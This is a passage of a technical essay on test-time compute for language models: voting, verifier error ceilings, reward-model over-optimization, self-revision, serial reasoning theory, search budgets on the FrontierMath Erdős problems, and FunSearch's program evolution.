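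A majority vote submits the most common answer without checking any of them. This works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many attempts is almost never right, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most software. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. In 16 attempts at each question, the open-weight model K2 found the correct answer at least once for about 34% of the questions, but the vote picked it for only about 12%.

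A learned judge, which is a model that assesses answers, can be used on almost anything but makes the most mistakes. In data that Iyengar analyzed, eight language-model judges accepted 93% of the correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and 51% of the wrong ones. Whether votes or judges work better depends on the subject, however, because judges vary so much between subjects. A score that combined many weak judges chose correctly on 86 to 93% of the mathematics problems but on only about 43% of the GPQA science questions, where one call to a single judge did better.

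### When wrong answers pass the tests

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and the tests accept every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones pass. An accepted answer is therefore right about 34% of the time, and making more attempts does not change that percentage.

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the share of correct attempts the evaluator accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts it accepts. An attempt passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, Iyengar proves that its chance of success after N attempts is

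(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect evaluator | Success if 2% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 33.6% |
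| 10,000 | 100% | 33.6% |

The flaw in the tests hardly matters at ten attempts but accounts for nearly all the failures at 500. A high ceiling requires f to be well below p. In this example, a 90% ceiling would require tests that accept only about one wrong answer in 900. The original tests would be good enough for a problem that the model solves half the time, since 98% of accepted answers would be correct. False acceptances therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where a system needs the most attempts.

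Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the evaluator and much larger hidden test suites to check which accepted programs worked. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the hidden ones if they came from a weaker model. For many of the weaker models, accuracy with unlimited attempts would still have been below GPT-4o's accuracy with one. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

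In an apparent contradiction, Iyengar found that the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to detect. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at these rates 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. A developer who changes the generator therefore has to measure the evaluator's errors again.

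### When to stop trying

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a cost of c. Submitting is then worthwhile only if the chance that the accepted answer is correct exceeds

c / (1 + c),

which is 80% when a wrong program costs four times what a correct one is worth. That chance falls as the attempts go on, because the tasks still unsolved are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

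With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even if computation was free. When errors did enough harm, the best limit was zero. When errors did little harm, Code Llama and the Command models could make many more attempts before the losses outweighed the gains. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the results varied between models. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks were short exercises, so the limit of five is not a general rule.

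An evaluator that rejects too many candidates can also reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar tested a language model that judged software repairs on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem, discarding every repair that scored below 0.5 cut the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because no second attempt could replace a correct repair that the judge rejected. His planning method, which estimates error rates from a small labeled sample, chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

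### Over-optimization of an imperfect score

The candidate that best-of-N submits may have the highest score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. As N grows, the system picks from further out in the tail of the scores, where the evaluator may be less reliable. Over-optimization means that the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. (Evolved programs can exploit their scorers in the same way.)

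Researchers measure how far selection moves the output from the original distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For best-of-N it has an exact value. Let u be the share of the model's candidates that score below a given one. For a single random candidate, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N its density is N × u^(N−1), so if no scores tie, the divergence is

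∫ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence between best-of-N's output distribution and the model's own is about 1.4 nats for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and only 10 for 60,000. Best-of-N therefore needs a very large number of candidates to move far from what the model would have produced without it.

The effect on quality depends on the distribution of the scoring errors. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of the selected candidate then rises in a fixed proportion to its score:

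Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half the gain in score is a real gain in quality. The top-scoring of 100 candidates scores 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average but is only 1.8 better than average. Raising N to 10,000 still helps, because the top-scoring candidate then scores 5.4 above average and is 2.7 better.

The result is very different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct, and that correct ones score around 2 and wrong ones around 0. The table shows the share of candidates at each score that are correct, for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and for heavy-tailed errors that follow a standard Cauchy distribution.

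| Score | Correct, with normal errors | Correct, with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 36% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 22% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 15% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% |

A very high score is nearly proof that the answer is correct if the scoring errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it mostly indicates a large error. In the heavy-tailed case, the highest of 100 scores exceeds 20 about four times in five, and at most 12% of candidates with such scores are correct, so choosing the top-scoring candidate is barely better than choosing one at random.

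### Measurements with reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimization with reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models then selected answers, and the researchers treated the large model's scores as the true quality of those answers.

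Real quality first rose with N and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

quality = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. If the peak came at a thousand candidates, the formula would put the return to the starting level at about 50 billion, so under best-of-N the decline is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

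Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, selected better answers. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gave better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but the quality of its answers peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the decline in quality is that selection favors answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep giving them higher scores even when the extra text no longer helps. Normally distributed errors in the score cannot explain the decline, because quality would then keep rising with the score.

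The generators and reward models came from the GPT-3 family, so the constants are out of date. The experiment also leaves out mistakes in human judgment, because a model took the place of people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the results. It also cites later work that found the same rise and fall in systems trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

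### Selection with every call charged

Judging candidates also takes computation, which many comparisons leave out of the budget. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted every call in its benchmark, SELF-POT, toward the budget. It tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 in a computer terminal. Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5.5 made one attempt at each task for comparison.

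In one arrangement, a model wrote three programs for each problem, then acted as judge, reading all three and choosing one to submit. Yang and colleagues later applied two other selection rules to the same saved programs. The first kept the judge's choice but submitted the first non-empty program whenever the judge returned nothing usable. The second did not use the judge and submitted the program that passed the most public examples, the sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem. Across five models and 100 problems, at least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases.

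| Selection rule | Correct out of 500 | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one separate attempt | 419 | – |
| Model as judge | 376 | 82% |
| Model as judge, first program if judging fails | 437 | 96% |
| Most public examples passed | 453 | 99% |

Having the judge choose among three programs gave a worse result than a single attempt. Much of the loss came from failures in the judging step rather than poor judgment, and 61 correct programs were lost this way because the system had no fallback. The model GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, and in 27 of the 33 losses it made no valid choice. A few lines of ordinary code would have prevented the losses from failed judging.

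Choosing by the public examples worked even better, and leaving out the judge cut the cost by 12 to 49%, depending on the model. The examples are imperfect tests, but with only three candidates from models that are usually right, there were few wrong programs that could pass them. The same rule would be much riskier with 10,000 attempts at a problem that the model almost never solves.

On mathematics problems, which come without public examples, the judge with a fallback got 186 of 292 cases right, compared with 182 for a majority vote over the same answers. The difference could easily be due to chance, and voting cost 12 to 21% less. Some models chose badly. Qwen3-Next, for example, found a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted only 30 of them, because it picked the wrong candidate for the other eight.

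Extra attempts with a cheap model did not always cost less than one attempt with a better model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three attempts and a judge solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems at $0.176 each, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single attempt at $0.103 each. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, so its three attempts would then cost slightly less than Opus's one, but they would still solve fewer problems. In programming, a single attempt by DeepSeek solved 99 of 100 problems for about a cent each, so search could have solved at most one more.

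In the app workflows and the terminal, a failed attempt leaves changes behind, so the models compared plans and carried out only one. None of the arrangements raised the average score. Two of the models mostly failed before carrying out any plan, so the experiment is weak evidence about the value of comparing plans.

### When self-revision helps

A model can also criticize its first answer and rewrite it. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

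(1 − p) × r − p × d,

which is positive when p < r / (r + d). If revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, it helps a model that starts below 80%. A model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5.

Yang and colleagues' own trials contain too few changes to estimate these rates well. Revision raised DeepSeek's score from 46 to 48 of the 60 mathematics problems, but one of the two gains came from filling in an empty answer. Qwen3-Next's score fell from 31 to 30. The clearest change was in the app workflows, where DeepSeek's successes fell from 78 to 55 of 160 when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

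### How far more judging can go

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. On BrowseComp, Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 needed about 75 search tool calls to produce an answer and 18 to check one. Taking a vote among eight attempts got 35.7% of the questions right. Using 560 more tool calls for further attempts raised accuracy to 40.8%, while using about 100 for checking instead raised it to 45%. The sample had only 100 questions, but the difference in the number of calls is large.

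A second check helps most when its errors are independent of those of the first. In the example with a ceiling of 34%, a second test that independently accepted 2% of wrong answers would raise the ceiling to 96%. But language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. More judging raises the ceiling only if it lowers the ratio of wrong acceptances to correct ones. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. On the mathematics problems, the vote accepted slightly more correct answers and slightly more wrong ones, and success hardly changed. On the science questions, it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

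Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied models that judge their own answers. They took pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and measured the probability q that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. This error splits into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which comes from scores that differ between runs. If a model puts a pair in the wrong order 30% of the time, averaging many scores will usually correct the order, but at 70% averaging usually makes the mistake more consistent.

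The team used two small models to generate 128 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and puzzles. More judging steadily reduced the variance, but the bias fell at first and then leveled off. They extrapolated that, with enough judging, bias would account for 91 to 99% of the remaining error. Scoring answers in random groups of four raised selection accuracy by up to seven points over the best earlier method, but accuracy still leveled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage.

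Large models have this problem too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among eight of its own attempts at terminal tasks, scored about nine points below its coverage. In a preliminary test, Buvanesh and colleagues reduced the bias in one small model's rankings by having other models judge its answers.

Errors in judging answers can also build up when a system writes new answers by combining old ones. Buvanesh and colleagues found that with such a method, going from 8 to 128 candidates per round took about 16 times the computation and lowered accuracy on programming problems by six points. On one problem, the share of answers that tried to call an unavailable tool rose from 5.8% in the first set to 40% after repeated rounds of combination. Scoring the answers after each round and dropping the worse half brought that share close to zero.

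### Virtual screening for drugs

Chemists face the same difficulty when they search for drugs by computer. A docking program fits a model of each molecule into a pocket of a target protein and estimates how tightly the two would bind. Suppliers now offer to make billions of different molecules on request, so chemists can dock far more candidates than they could test in a laboratory.

*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) compared a library of 3 million molecules with libraries of more than a billion. The best scores improved in proportion to the logarithm of the library's size. But the larger libraries contained more of the rare molecules that score well only because of errors in the scoring function. If one molecule in a million is like this, a library of 3 million contains three and a library of a billion contains a thousand, enough to fill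 the list of molecules a laboratory would test.

Laboratory results suggest that larger libraries are still worth searching. Liu and colleagues, in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. The share that worked was about twice as high as in an earlier screen of 99 million molecules. The comparison is rough because the earlier team tested only 44 molecules, and success rates vary widely in samples that small.

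Chemists can also check the top-scoring molecules with a second method that makes different errors. Wu and colleagues did this for the enzyme AmpC in *Identifying artifacts from large library docking* (2024), using more detailed physical calculations. They then had 128 high-scoring molecules made and tested, including 39 that the second method had marked as probable errors. None of those 39 measurably inhibited the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did.

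## Longer reasoning and larger budgets per problem

When a model makes independent attempts at a problem, it can't use what it worked out in one attempt in the next. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, can build on what it has already tried. Asked for two whole numbers that add up to 27 and multiply to 180, it might try 10 and 17 and get 170. Numbers with the same sum have a larger product when they are closer together, so it next tries 12 and 15, which work. The model is the generator when it writes a step and the evaluator when it checks one, and it backs up by returning to an earlier point and writing a different continuation. Developers strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning.

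In serial search, later steps use the results of earlier ones, which can save a great deal of work. Suppose a solution takes six steps, with five options at each step and only one of them right. A complete attempt that picks at random has a 1 in 15,625 (5^6) chance of success, so independent attempts need about 94,000 steps on average. A model that correctly checks each step before moving on, and never repeats a wrong option, needs three tries per step on average, or 18 in total.

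The saving depends on how soon the model can detect a mistake. If a wrong step looks fine until two steps later, the model may have to write 30 more steps (5 + 25) before it can rule that step out. If it never notices the mistake, everything it writes afterward builds on that mistake, whereas a separate attempt would start afresh. Serial search is also slow, because each token depends on the ones before it. A hundred attempts can run at once on a hundred machines, but a chain of reasoning a hundred times longer takes at least a hundred times as long.

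### What a transformer can compute without intermediate steps

Some problems seem to need steps done one after another, however large the model is. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on all the tokens at once. If a calculation has a thousand steps and each needs the result of the one before, a hundred layers are too few unless there is a shortcut. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it gets another pass through all its layers, with that result as part of the input.

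Researchers make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the comparison works because attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, behave like parallel stages of computation. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1.

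Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. Computer scientists widely conjecture that no circuit in TC⁰ can work out the final order for lists of every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can do it if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the length of the list, for instance by writing down the order of the cups after each instruction. Not every problem with a long input requires intermediate steps. A transformer can tell directly whether a list contains an odd number of ones, because its layers can count the ones in parallel.

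*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) applies the same reasoning to school mathematics. If a transformer's depth is fixed and its width grows as a power of the problem size, some arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations are too large for it to solve directly.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of intermediate steps. In the table, n is the length of the input.

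| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| proportional to n | anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass over the input, such as tracking the cups |
| proportional to n² | also whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
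| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which it would help. Their general result places the transformer between two ordinary computers:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²).

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The left half holds because the transformer can write one token for each step of the machine and look back through those tokens to recover what the machine has in memory. The right half holds because an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer, which writes t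 tokens and compares each with at most n + t earlier ones.

### What the theorems leave open

The claim that intermediate steps add power depends on unproved conjectures, such as the one about the cups. The constructions use an idealized transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, each part of its attention mechanism spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects, and a token cannot attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal also had to slightly change how the network rescales its internal numbers between layers.

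The results concern inputs of unlimited length, but every real model has a limit. With n² intermediate steps, an input of 1,000 tokens would need about a million tokens, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example of a context window. Even without that limit, a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n would be enough to solve every SAT problem only if P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Long reasoning therefore probably can't avoid the exponential growth that limits exhaustive search in general.

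Most importantly for trained models, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume that every step is carried out exactly. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.999, and never corrects itself, completes a thousand steps without error 37% of the time and ten thousand steps about once in 22,000 attempts. Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, did worse as the chain of dependent calculations grew longer. Checking and backing up, which the constructions do not use, make long chains practical for real models.

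Parallel sampling gets around the depth limit only where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so 276 random guesses have a 90% chance of including the right one. But something then has to identify the right guess, and checking the final order seems to take as much serial work as finding it.

### Fitting the method to the problem

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared serial and parallel search in an early controlled study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. To measure how difficult each problem was for this model, they had it attempt each one 2,048 times, then sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate.

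For one set of experiments they trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Existing human labels did not work well, because even best-of-N easily exploited a reward model trained on them. The researchers instead had PaLM complete the solution many times from each step and trained the reward model to predict how often the completions were right. They then compared three ways of searching with it:

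1. Best-of-N, in this version, adds up the scores of the solutions that give the same final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins.
2. Beam search scores partial solutions. With N = 16 and a beam width of 4, it samples 16 opening steps, keeps the best four, samples four continuations of each and repeats.
3. Lookahead search does the same, but before scoring a step it writes up to k further steps to see where the solution is heading. This takes k + 1 times as much computation.

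With small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. As the budget rose toward 256 solutions, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search, the most elaborate of the three, generally did worst for the same computation. Snell and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of the reward model. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

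The average combines very different results across problems. Beam search got worse on the two easiest groups as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, where the model rarely finds the right path on its own. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

In a second set of experiments, Snell and colleagues trained the model to revise its own answers. They used sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, and chose wrong answers that resembled the correct one so that the model would learn to edit instead of starting again. Its accuracy kept rising gradually well beyond four revisions, but revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. If it also repaired 10% of wrong answers, the formula for self-revision implies that another round would help only while fewer than 21% of answers were correct. To avoid losing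 correct answers, the team chose the best answer from the whole chain instead of the last one. A chain of revisions then did slightly better than the same number of parallel attempts.

Using the whole budget for a single chain worked best on easy problems, while running several chains in parallel worked best on difficult ones, presumably because a chain that starts with the wrong approach tends to stick with it. Choosing the best split for each difficulty level matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256. Choosing the best search method for each level gave a similar reduction, from 64 answers to 16.

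These savings do not count the compute used to measure difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tried a version that needs no answer key, using the reward model's average score instead of the success rate, but it also took 2,048 attempts per problem, 32 times the 64 answers it was meant to reduce. In practice, a developer would need a way to recognize difficult problems with much less compute. Even a perfect method that used no compute would have reduced the total here by at most a factor of four.

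### Where a larger model was the better purchase

Snell and colleagues then asked whether the same computation would do more good as a larger model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating G tokens takes about 2NG. A model with M times as many parameters multiplies both. If the developer keeps the smaller model and spends the difference on search, its computation per question can grow by a factor of

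M + 3 × (D/G) × (M − 1).

The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer per question. The number of answers the smaller model can generate within its compute budget depends heavily on how much people will use it.

| Tokens generated in use, as a multiple of training tokens (G/D) | Answers per question from the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

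With light use, search with the smaller model did better on easy and medium questions and on some of the difficult ones. With heavy use, or when most questions were difficult, the larger model was usually the better choice. The break-even point in Hex also depends on the amount of use, but the language model results show that difficulty matters too. When the smaller model almost never gets a question right, 258 of its answers may be less useful than one from a better model.

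The comparison favors search in one respect, because the larger model did not use search and the smaller one had extra training in revising or scoring answers. The larger model also had more parameters but no more training data, which is not the most efficient use of training compute. Both models predate reasoning models, which check and revise their answers without special training for each benchmark, though Yang and colleagues found that these revisions do not always help. The boundary between "medium" and "difficult" questions has surely moved since 2024, but a larger budget still helps little on questions that are too hard for the model.

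### Fewer tokens, longer waits

Monte Carlo tree search is also serial, because the scores of earlier rollouts determine where each new one goes. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for language models, which has no opponent and scores the reasoning instead of the result of a game. Beam search instead extends a fixed number of solutions in parallel.

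In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared tree search using 12 rollouts with beam search using eight beams. Tree search generated fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. The gap in tokens widened when both methods stopped at the first solution with a high enough score, because by then beam search had already generated tokens for the other seven beams.

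This saving makes the search slower, since each rollout waits for the one before. The search takes longest on problems where no solution scores well enough and it runs to its limit. Kim and colleagues added a rule that stops the search early when every open line of reasoning scores below a threshold. They score a line by multiplying the scores of its steps, none of which exceeds 1, so the product can never rise as the line grows. If the threshold is 0.3 and the first two steps score 0.6 and 0.4, the line scores 0.24 and no continuation can bring it back up to the threshold.

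Applied strictly, this rule ended only about 5% of searches on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The researchers relaxed it by ignoring lines that began with a low-scoring step. Combined with running some rollouts in parallel, this cut the time by which 99% of requests had finished by a factor of up to 2.83, without reducing accuracy. The rule depends on accurate scores from the evaluator, because it will also end a search whose correct line has a low score.

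### Open problems at $300 each

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each of the benchmark's 68 open problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Each model worked as an agent that could run programs, delegate parts of the task to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, numbers 74 and 126, and the other four models solved none.

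Adamczewski and Bloom later made further attempts with Astra and listed the cost of every solution. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so readers can use the costs to count how many attempts would have finished within a smaller budget.

| Spending limit per attempt | Problem 74, solved out of 6 | Problem 126, solved out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 0 |
| $100 | 2 | 0 |
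| $150 | 3 | 0 |
| $200 | 4 | 2 |
| $250 | 5 | 4 |
| $300 | 6 | 4 |

By these figures, stopping attempts early and starting again would have cost more than letting them finish. Attempts at problem 74 cost $159 each on average when left to finish. If the researchers had stopped every attempt at $100 and started a new one, they would have spent about $266 per solution. For problem 126, a $200 limit would have raised the cost from $211 to $374. Stopping early would make no difference if an attempt were as likely to succeed in its first $50 of work as in its fourth. On these two problems, later spending was more likely to produce a solution, as one would expect if an attempt builds on its earlier work.

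There were only ten attempts, the setup varied between them, and they covered the two problems on which Astra always succeeded. Starting again can also lead to a different argument, a benefit that the cost doesn't reflect. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126.

### Why $220,000 does not give a scaling curve

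Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. The three additional ones were number 1, a question about sets of whole numbers that dates back to 1931, and numbers 548 and 571. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. That is about eleven times the cost for two and a half times the solutions, but these two results don't necessarily show how the number of solutions grows with spending.

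But the extra money paid for both larger limits and more attempts, and the agent's setup also changed. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 once each in three attempts. The successful attempts cost $363 and $617, both above the original limit, so these solutions required a larger budget, but the failed attempts show that luck also mattered. The number of attempts also differed between problems. Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, for a total of 172. A model that solves a problem half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, so a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a particular problem.

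OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs using the rates of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a disproof of problem 1 at $405. The $20,000 figure matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but actual spending was closer to $37,000.

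The mistake provides the cleanest comparison in the data. Within a single run and setup, a $300 limit yields two solutions and a limit of about $550 yields three. The difference is only one problem, and the comparison is imperfect because the agent could see its remaining budget. When it had really spent $300, the display showed about $140 left. The agent might have worked differently with a display showing that the budget was nearly spent. For the same reason, researchers cannot run every problem with a high limit and use those runs to determine the results for lower limits.

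A proper curve would require running the same agent on the same problems while varying the limit and the number of attempts separately. Setting the limit in tokens would avoid the trouble with prices. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such a budget for another set of open problems, with four runs per problem and a million output tokens per run. The evaluator would still affect the result, because part of the Erdős budget goes into writing the proof in Lean, and a model could find a correct argument but use up the budget before finishing the Lean proof. According to Epoch AI, an 18-page proof of an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked.

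The cost per solution also depends on whether it includes failed attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten other open problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, the tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's rates. Noam Brown, who now works at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each. On the Erdős problems, Astra's 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or $330 each. Including the failed attempts, each of the five solved problems cost about $44,000.

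By October 29, 2026, the number of solved Erdős problems in the set had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. AI could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve only weeks earlier. OpenAI did not state a budget for each proof, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from longer search.

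## Evolving programs with a language model

An evolutionary search stores earlier work outside the model, in a collection of scored programs that later requests can draw on, whereas a model that reasons for hours keeps its earlier work in one long text. Genetic programming, which improves programs by variation and selection, long predates language models. Programmers had to design a list of allowed changes for each problem, and the computer applied them at random. A language model has learned from code that people wrote, so the changes it proposes are more often useful.

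### The loop

FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, shows the method in a simple form. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch then repeats five steps:

1. It picks two programs from its collection, favoring high scores and short code.
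2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labeled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the first line of an empty version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid result.
5. If the program is valid, FunSearch stores it with its score.

The model is frozen, so the collection holds everything the search has learned. (Some newer systems also train the model during the search.)

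A search that always builds on its best program can get stuck on variants of one idea. FunSearch therefore divides its programs among separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every test input. It picks a group first, then a program from that group, so that many near-copies of one program can't crowd out a different one.

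FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set in n dimensions is a collection of points, each with n coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the candidate space has about 3^1600 members, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any found before. Only four of 140 runs found one of that size. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least one success requires about 80 runs, so the discovery also depended on repeated sampling, where each attempt was a whole evolutionary search.

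### Why search over programs instead of objects

In FunSearch, the model writes a short function that gives every point a priority, instead of listing 512 points directly. A fixed procedure then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line.

A small problem shows why this can help. The task is to choose as many of the numbers 1 to 100 as possible so that no chosen number is the sum of two chosen numbers, or of one chosen number added to itself. The best possible answer has 50 numbers. A search that adds and removes single numbers might arrive at the 40 numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 5. To add any other number, it would have to remove at least ten, so every small change makes the set worse. A program can describe the same set in one line, "keep n if n mod 5 is 1 or 4". Changing that line to "keep n if n is odd" produces an optimal answer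 in one step.

The advantage depends on good solutions having short descriptions. FunSearch found a program of only a few lines that generates a set of 237,984 vectors, which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones. Short programs can also work on larger problems than the ones they evolved on. FunSearch used small test cases to evolve a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On the largest cases in the same benchmark, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the standard "best fit" rule.

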